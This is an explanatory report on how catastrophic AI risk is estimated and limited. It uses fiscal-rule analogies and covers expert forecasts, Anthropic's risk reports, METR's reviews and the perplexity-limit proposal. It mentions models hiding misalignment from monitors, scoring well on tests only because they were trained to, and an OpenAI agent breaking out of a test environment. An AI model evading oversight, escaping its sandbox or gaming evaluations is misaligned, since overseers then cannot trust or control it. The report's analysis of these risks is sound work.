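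In August, most economists consulted for *Expertos se suman al CFA y dudan que el gobierno logre cumplir* (Alonso, 2026) saw risks to the 2026 target. By October, the finance ministry expected to do slightly better than the target. The council was less confident about the following years. Cooperativa reported that it saw a more than 50% chance of public debt passing its prudent limit of 45% of GDP within three years, and called for permanent measures to strengthen public finances.

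## How catastrophic AI risk is estimated and how far the estimates differ

Chile's copper experts forecast a price that anyone can eventually look up. People who estimate catastrophic AI risk can't expect to check their estimates this way, because if no catastrophe happens, they still won't know how likely it was. Their estimates also differ by much larger factors than estimates of potential output do, partly because the people making them are often answering different questions.

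### What the number refers to

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk depends on which harm it counts, how large that harm must be, how long a period it covers and which safeguards it assumes. Changing any of these can multiply the estimate, even if the forecaster's views about AI stay the same.

Definitions of a catastrophe range from 50 deaths to human extinction. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples of catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about harm involving more than a million deaths or more than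 $100 billion in losses (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The two halves of that last definition may not match. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, so an expert who adds up many small losses could easily reach $100 billion, while one who imagines a single disaster might not. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their severity scale could move some risks above or below a 10% probability.

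A longer period also raises the estimate. If the risk is a constant 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3% over ten years (1 − 0.997¹⁰) and about 20% over 75 years.

Safeguards can matter just as much. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as they were. With practical safeguards, only five remained above 10%. An AI model therefore has no single level of risk. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for monitoring AI risk, notes that the level can change with the conditions of deployment.

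Some papers, including *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm instead of a probability. A 0.1% yearly chance of a million deaths and a 10% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths both give 1,000 expected deaths a year. But if a catastrophe means at least 100,000 deaths, the first case has a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and the second has none. The same case can therefore meet a limit on expected harm and exceed a limit on the probability of catastrophe, or the reverse.

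An estimate should also make clear whether it covers the total risk of a certain kind of catastrophe or only the risk that AI adds. For example, people could cause an epidemic without help from AI, and a limit on AI developers should presumably not count that risk.

### Asking for probabilities and multiplying them

Expert elicitation means asking informed people for probabilities. Researchers often use the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote and then revise their answers. Some studies include superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting near-term events.

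Expert elicitation can be used even when there are no data, but experts may give too much weight to a recent failure or a much-discussed theory, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out. A single overall probability also doesn't show where two experts disagree.

A quantitative risk model splits a path to harm into steps, estimates each one and multiplies the results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine four quantities:

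expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 50 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage rises to $30 million. The model also divides an attack into stages and estimates the probability of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the one before.

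If a catastrophe requires an attacker to obtain a dangerous capability, use it successfully and cause damage that spreads widely, its probability can be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of those steps. This makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but it also compounds the errors in each estimate.

1. Each step really has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.
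2. Analysts put each step at 30%, three times too high, and calculate 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.
3. The threefold error at each step has become a 27-fold error in the result.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when estimates are multiplied. If each of three estimates is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, and the errors are independent, the product is wrong by a factor of 27 a quarter of the time and by a factor of three otherwise. In practice, the same experts usually estimate all the steps, and someone who overestimates the probability of one step will probably overestimate the next, so the errors are less likely to cancel.

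Leaving out a route to harm makes the estimate too low. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing the step is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. A model that includes only one of them gives 10%, just over half the correct figure.

Engineers have used such models since the 1970s to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify most failures in advance, whereas general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in many unforeseen ways. They found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Modellers have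 made more progress with misuse, where they can at least draw on past crimes and attacks.

### The tournament of 2022 and later forecasts

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about human extinction and other disasters over four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

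The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed this eightfold gap. Misunderstanding probably doesn't fully explain it, since the participants had plenty of time to read each other's reasons.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI's progress on standard tests. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

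| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts did better on these questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38. The AI results are a reason to take the experts' view of AI progress more seriously. They are weaker evidence for the 3% figure, because extinction also depends on what AI systems would do with their abilities and how people would respond.

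The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts did, but that panel had different members, so the shift doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds.

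Question wording causes trouble even for specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an early report from this panel because the report misdescribed how the institute had framed a question about AI progress.

Opinions on loss of control differ at least as widely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an international review in which some experts thought loss of control implausible within the next several years and others thought it likely.

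### A capability that arrived years early

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of AI and biological risk, summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

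The institute then asked for the same probability assuming AI had reached certain capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments. Assuming this capability, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached this level by April 2025. If a regulator had limited this risk to 1% a year, the experts' baseline estimate would have been within the limit, but their estimate assuming AI had this capability would have exceeded it. Their error about the date could therefore have been enough to change whether the risk was judged to be within the limit.

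The study's median risk estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass the models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Forecasters erred in the other direction in a later experiment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven superforecasters and experts predicted how many novices would complete three core tasks.

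| | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. AI had done much better than forecasters expected on a written test about laboratory work, but then helped novices in a real laboratory much less than forecasters expected. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the group that had AI.

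The forecasters also estimated the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of up to 200. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results of the trial. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them didn't change their estimate.

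Forecasters in the earlier study put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI had passed it by the time of this survey, yet the median starting estimate was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The comparison is rough because the surveys had different participants and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But it suggests that a regulator can't simply switch to the conditional forecast once AI meets the condition.

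### From test results to probabilities

Risk models are meant to make the link between a test and a harm explicit. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pilot in which experts were told which hacking exercises an AI model could solve and used this to estimate the probability of a step in a cyberattack.

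SaferAI, the organisation behind that pilot, later built the nine models of cyberattacks that use the four-part formula. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one model, and an AI system simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine. For the model that both estimated, the increase in total risk from AI was much larger under the human experts' estimates, in places over ten times as large. The two sets of probabilities were fairly close, but the AI system's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, a factor of about three. The formula multiplies several such quantities, so these differences compound. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

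In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled epidemics that a single attacker or very small group might start. His model has six parameters, from the number of people in each group of potential attackers to the number who might die. He put the yearly probability of such an epidemic at 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. He estimated that it would rise to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, if AI gave substantial help with laboratory work and planning and nobody added safeguards.

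The AI capability therefore raises his central estimate about sevenfold, but the top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom. Six experts and five superforecasters arrived at similar medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but they had first read a draft of his reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their uncertainty also grew through the steps of the estimate, from about tenfold for the number of capable people to a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and a thousandfold for expected deaths.

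Anterola and colleagues use a cyber model to estimate that public access to an AI system as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. The figure is proportional to their estimate of existing damage, which ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That uncertainty alone puts the added damage between about $14 billion and $136 billion. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the added damage from phishing and other common attacks, the total added damage would fall to about $31 billion.

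Almost three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from these common attacks, so the total gives little information about the chance of a single catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same approach to biological weapons but concluded that there was too little evidence for a numerical estimate.

The main probability estimates are hard to compare because they cover different events:

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
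|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Institute's 2025 study | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with the AI capability |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | One year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with the AI capabilities |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5%, with existing practices |

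The 21.5% has an interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which is narrower than Righetti's ranges but reflects only how precisely the survey measured the experts' average opinion. That average could be far from the true risk, however many experts took part.

### What later evidence can correct

Later data help economists re-estimate a past output gap, as they did with Spain's gap for 2007. A year without an AI catastrophe provides much less information about the risk, because that was the most likely outcome under almost every estimate.

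Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly risk is either 0.3% or 1.5%, and considers the two equally likely.

1. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.7% under the lower figure and 98.5% under the higher one.
2. After one such year, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50% to 98.5 / (98.5 + 99.7) = 49.7%.
3. After ten such years, it is still about 47%.

The higher figure would become half as likely as the lower one only after about 57 years without a catastrophe. By then, neither figure would describe the AI systems in use. A catastrophe in the first year would raise the probability of the higher figure to 83%, but a limit is meant to prevent catastrophes.

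A one-sided error is harder to find in estimates of catastrophic AI risk than in estimates of output gaps. The IMF kept revising its output gaps for the euro area upward, which showed economists that its earlier estimates were usually too low. If experts always put catastrophic AI risk at a third of its true level, no similar pattern of revisions would appear, and nobody would know how large a correction to make.

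A change in the estimate is also hard to interpret. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could mean that the earlier figure was wrong or that AI has become more dangerous. Economists avoid this confusion by re-estimating the gap for the same past year. Forecasters can partly avoid it by asking repeatedly about the same future year and stating which capabilities and safeguards they assume. The institute's two surveys about 2028 come close to this, though a proper comparison would need the same participants and the same definition.

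Researchers can score forecasts of intermediate events, such as test results, the date when AI reaches a capability or the success rate in a laboratory trial. So far, forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory, so the results don't suggest a simple correction. Accuracy on these questions is also of little help in estimating the final risk. In the survey linked to the trial, the 15 most accurate forecasters initially gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of an outbreak, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, which is a small difference given how widely individual estimates vary.

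A better record on intermediate questions would still improve the steps of a risk model that researchers can test, but other steps would continue to depend on judgement. Some of Righetti's weakest evidence was on how many capable people would try to cause an epidemic, which no test of an AI model can measure.

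## Limits that depend on estimated AI risk, and a proposed measurable substitute

Part of the risk from AI depends on people and institutions, which no test of a model can measure. AI developers have therefore mostly set limits on what a model can do, which they can test. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers name in advance the capabilities that would create an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

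### What the existing limits apply to

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, "high" and "critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the high level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Each company judges for itself whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

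The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more to the companies that sign it, which set their own criteria for acceptable risk. These criteria must include measurable tiers based on capabilities and may also include risk estimates. Each company must then judge whether the risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin for uncertainty and normally bring in independent evaluators. The code allows a numerical risk limit but doesn't require one.

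Anthropic relies more on overall judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has capability thresholds, but it also publishes risk reports in which its own staff assess how much risk remains. One critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that the policy's third version had dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

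Anthropic also changed two of its thresholds between its February and August 2026 risk reports, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A developer can have good reasons to update a threshold, as Chile did when it revised its formula. But the same company sets the threshold, estimates how close its models are to it and decides what to do. Britain's Treasury was in a similar position before 2010.

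### Whether to limit the risk itself

A capability threshold doesn't show how much risk a developer is willing to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider stating that amount openly, as a risk limit. A developer could apply the limit directly, by estimating each model's risk and comparing the estimate with the limit, or indirectly, by using the limit to choose capability thresholds and testing models against those.

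Koessler and her co-authors recommend the indirect use for now. A risk limit is the more principled of the two, because it concerns the harm people want to avoid, but developers can't yet estimate the risk reliably. If estimates improve, risk limits should guide decisions more directly. They also think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to set these limits.

The forecasts of biological risk from 2025 can illustrate the indirect use.

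1. A regulator decides that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths should stay below 1%.
2. Experts put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems.
3. The regulator makes that capability the threshold. A developer whose model passes the test must add safeguards.
4. From then on, developers only have to run the test. Nobody needs to estimate the risk again for each new model.

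This would have worked fairly well in April 2025, when an AI model reached that level years early, because the test would have triggered the safeguards immediately. But any error in the second step stays in the threshold until someone reviews it. When other forecasters estimated a similar risk after AI had passed the test, their median was again 0.3%, so the threshold may have been too strict.

The case for binding numerical limits is that capability thresholds leave the total risk uncontrolled. Suppose a regulator would accept a yearly risk of 1%, and a model adds 0.4% through each of three independent routes. If each capability is just below its own threshold, the developer complies, but the total risk is 1 − 0.996³, or about 1.2%. Two developers who define a dangerous capability differently can also both comply while taking very different risks. A limit that a regulator fixes in advance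 is also harder to relax when a profitable model is ready for release.

Other industries already have limits that depend on estimated risk. Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically only about once in a billion flight hours. But engineers can base their estimates on thousands of tests of an aircraft's parts and decades of accident records.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that comparable evidence exists for loss of control. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good results on behavioural tests may show only that the system learned in training to do well on such tests. Cotra also points out that companies rarely make claims about risk that outsiders can verify or refute, so plans to audit those claims are somewhat premature.

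If she is right, a developer under a binding limit could comply by choosing favourable assumptions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, so a 1% limit would have been exceeded on the experts' estimate but met on the superforecasters'. A binding limit would need a rule about whose estimate counts, and the existing frameworks mostly leave that to the developer.

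Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. These measures could produce some of the evidence that Cotra finds missing, whether or not a numerical limit follows.

### How Anthropic concluded that the risk was low

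Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. One part concerns misalignment, which means that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. Its main argument has four steps:

1. The models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without leaving evidence.
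2. The misalignment that Anthropic has already observed would cause little expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely if it would affect the model's behaviour generally. If it appears only in particular situations, the expected harm is low.
4. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

The other steps depend heavily on the first. Anthropic treats the absence of observed plots as evidence that there are none, which is reasonable only if it would probably have noticed them. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance each that a model has hidden misalignment, that this misalignment leads to a serious attempt at harm, and that monitoring misses the attempt. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

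If the models are better at hiding than Anthropic thinks, monitoring might miss half of the attempts. The reassuring test results would also be weaker evidence, so the chance of hidden misalignment might be 30%. This one mistaken assumption would raise the risk fifteenfold, to 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5%.

Anthropic states its conclusions in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". This avoids false precision, but nobody can compare "low" with a limit of 1% a year. Changes in wording are also hard to interpret. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the misalignment rating was "very low" in the previous report. The rise could reflect more capable models or less confidence in the old estimate, and Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

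Another change was clearly a revision in the fiscal sense. Anthropic discovered that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had contained a gap for eleven months, so it revised its view of a period it had already assessed for the worse. The error concerned something observable, as it does when a statistical office corrects past GDP.

### What outside reviewers could check

On 20 October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have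 detected a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could check whether its argument was sound and supported by the evidence it presented. They could also compare it with the public version, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not search Anthropic's records for evidence missing from both versions, or run their own tests on the models as part of the review.

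Their reason for agreeing also limits how long the agreement lasts, because a model's lack of ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, while safeguards that work may keep working for a while. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered much weaker models and already gave limited capabilities as part of the reason for accepting a low estimate. The October 2026 review came three months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had released another model in between.

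METR had much better access for its next reviews. From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and no veto over their published risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Both concern the danger that AI speeds up AI research too much for people to keep control.

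| | October review | November reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated AI research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report | Internal report and extensive private data |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto or redact | Could redact private information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Finding | Risk probably low, argument inadequate | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

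Giving the reviewers better access did not let readers check more. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had done so and how much the missing evidence mattered. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the central point. Even with access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

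Capability thresholds still require judgement. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, but METR was less sure that the models had stayed below the level at which Anthropic's policy calls for an early warning.

Outside review has still had some effect, although METR, like Chile's fiscal council, can only advise. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

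### Perplexity as a measurable substitute

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans, which is easier to measure than risk. AI companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

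A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p that it gave to the n tokens that actually followed:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens that actually appear in a text. The product is 1/64, so its perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

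Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the figures as showing how well each model predicted code held back from its training. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

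The proposal also has an economic purpose. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that careful companies fall behind without shared rules. After one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily halted work on its strongest models, which it said set it back against its competitors.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026) read their "evolving limits" as a fancy way of saying there are none. That criticism is too harsh if an independent body controls when the limits change, but fair if the companies do. Britain's budget target stayed a few years away partly because the government could keep moving the target year.

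### Anthropic's reply and an outside assessment

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for doing well. This can make the model much more capable without changing the pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

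| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that prohibited any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit at that level would have missed nearly all the progress between those models, although it would have caught the large improvements in pretraining since then.

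Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as capable, and this would cost almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. Perplexity is calculated from the product of the token probabilities, so a single zero would make it infinite.

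An auditor would notice that trick. Subtler tricks, such as splitting text into tokens differently or training the model to predict several tokens at once, are harder to judge because a company might do either for good reasons. Larsen and his co-authors, who study the future of AI independently of both companies, still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test, which a common limit would need because each company now measures loss on its own data.

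Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has a stake in the outcome. But Pachocki had himself listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of the measure, and Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

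They add that unused progress would accumulate under a limit. If better methods made training 50% more effective each year and the limit held for two years, a company could make a 2.25-fold jump as soon as the limit ended. They still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a delay gives people time to prepare and companies could add other limits later.

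Kaplan would combine loss with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants more attention to how much of the work on new models is done by AI and to whether monitoring is improving. These measures are more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, but they are harder to verify. METR needed private data to assess AI's effect on research, and readers still could not see most of the evidence.

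### The same trade-off as between a cash and a structural deficit

Auditors can check a cash deficit or a perplexity score without agreeing on a model of the economy or of a catastrophe. Both are imperfect measures, because a deficit can change when government policy has not, and a model can become much more capable while its perplexity stays the same. A structural balance and an estimate of catastrophic risk are closer to what the limits are meant to control, but people can dispute them indefinitely.

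Perplexity is a poorer substitute than the cash deficit, however. A 3% deficit ceiling is too strict in recessions and too lenient in booms. A perplexity limit would mostly be too lenient, because reinforcement learning adds capabilities that perplexity doesn't measure, and the limit would encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning. A deficit also matters in itself because it adds to public debt, whereas a model does no harm merely by predicting text well.

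Someone would also still have to estimate the risk to decide where to set the limit and when to relax it. The European Commission likewise still has to estimate potential output to set the spending paths in the EU's 2024 rules. But disputes over the risk estimate would arise only when officials set or change the limit, and a later revision to the estimate would not put a developer in breach for past conduct.

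Kaplan's combination of measures resembles the EU's fiscal rules after 2005, which paired structural targets with the 3% ceiling. The EU's experience suggests that companies and regulators should agree in advance which measure decides when the measures conflict, as loss and the capability score do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

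## A limit on estimated AI risk built from the fiscal designs

Suppose a regulator caps the yearly probability of a catastrophe from any one developer's AI models at 0.1%. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 100,000 people and asks 20 experts to estimate the probability. The figures for this limit are illustrative, and conclusions without a named source are inferences from them.

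A limit on each developer doesn't cap the total risk. If ten developers were exactly at the limit and their risks were independent, they would together create a risk of about 1% a year (1 − 0.999¹⁰).

### Twenty estimates and four answers

In a hypothetical panel of 20 experts, ten estimate the risk at 0.01%, six at 0.1%, three at 1% and one at 10%. The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest. Such a wide spread is plausible, because in a real survey about outbreaks in 2028, even the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of up to 200.

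| Formula | Calculation | Result | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add all 20 and divide by 20 | 0.69% | No |
| Trimmed mean, as in Chile | Drop the highest and lowest, average the other 18 | 0.21% | No |
| Geometric mean | Multiply all 20 and take the 20th root | 0.056% | Yes |
| Median | Take the midpoint of the 10th and 11th | 0.055% | Yes |

The developer complies under two formulas and breaks the limit under the other two, although all four use the same answers from the experts. If the regulator chose the formula after seeing the estimates, it would in effect be deciding whether the developer complies.

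Each formula has a weakness. A single estimate of 10% contributes more to the mean than the other 19 combined. Dropping the extremes hardly changed Chile's latest copper average, but here it lowers the mean by 70%, almost entirely because it removes the highest estimate. Dropping four estimates from each end instead of three lowers the result from 0.12% to 0.055%, which turns a breach into compliance.

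The median doesn't depend on how high the top estimates are. It would be the same if the three experts who say 1% said 50%. When estimates cluster, it can also jump because one expert changes their estimate. If one expert moves from 0.01% to 0.1%, the median rises from 0.055% to 0.1%, and if one moves from 0.1% to 0.01%, it falls to 0.01%.

Very low answers can pull the geometric mean down sharply, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from AI models, applies the geometric mean to odds instead of probabilities, which gives almost the same figure here (0.057%). Under its convention, one forecast of zero also makes the combined forecast zero, unless another forecaster is certain that the event will happen. A regulator using this formula would need to set a lowest permitted answer, or one careless expert could make the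 limit ineffective.

### Which formula suits rare events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this choice when it asked twelve specialists how often pipes and other parts of reactor cooling systems would break. No large break had ever happened, so the specialists had to extrapolate from cracks, leaks and small breaks. The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) reports that they mostly agreed about the causes, but their frequency estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

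The formula affected the results more than any other choice the NRC tested. For breaks at least 7 inches across in one type of reactor, the geometric mean gave about 7 in a million a year, and the arithmetic mean gave about 260 in a million. Most of the difference came from one specialist, who expected cracks in certain large pipes to lead straight to a major break and put the frequency about a hundred times higher than the others did.

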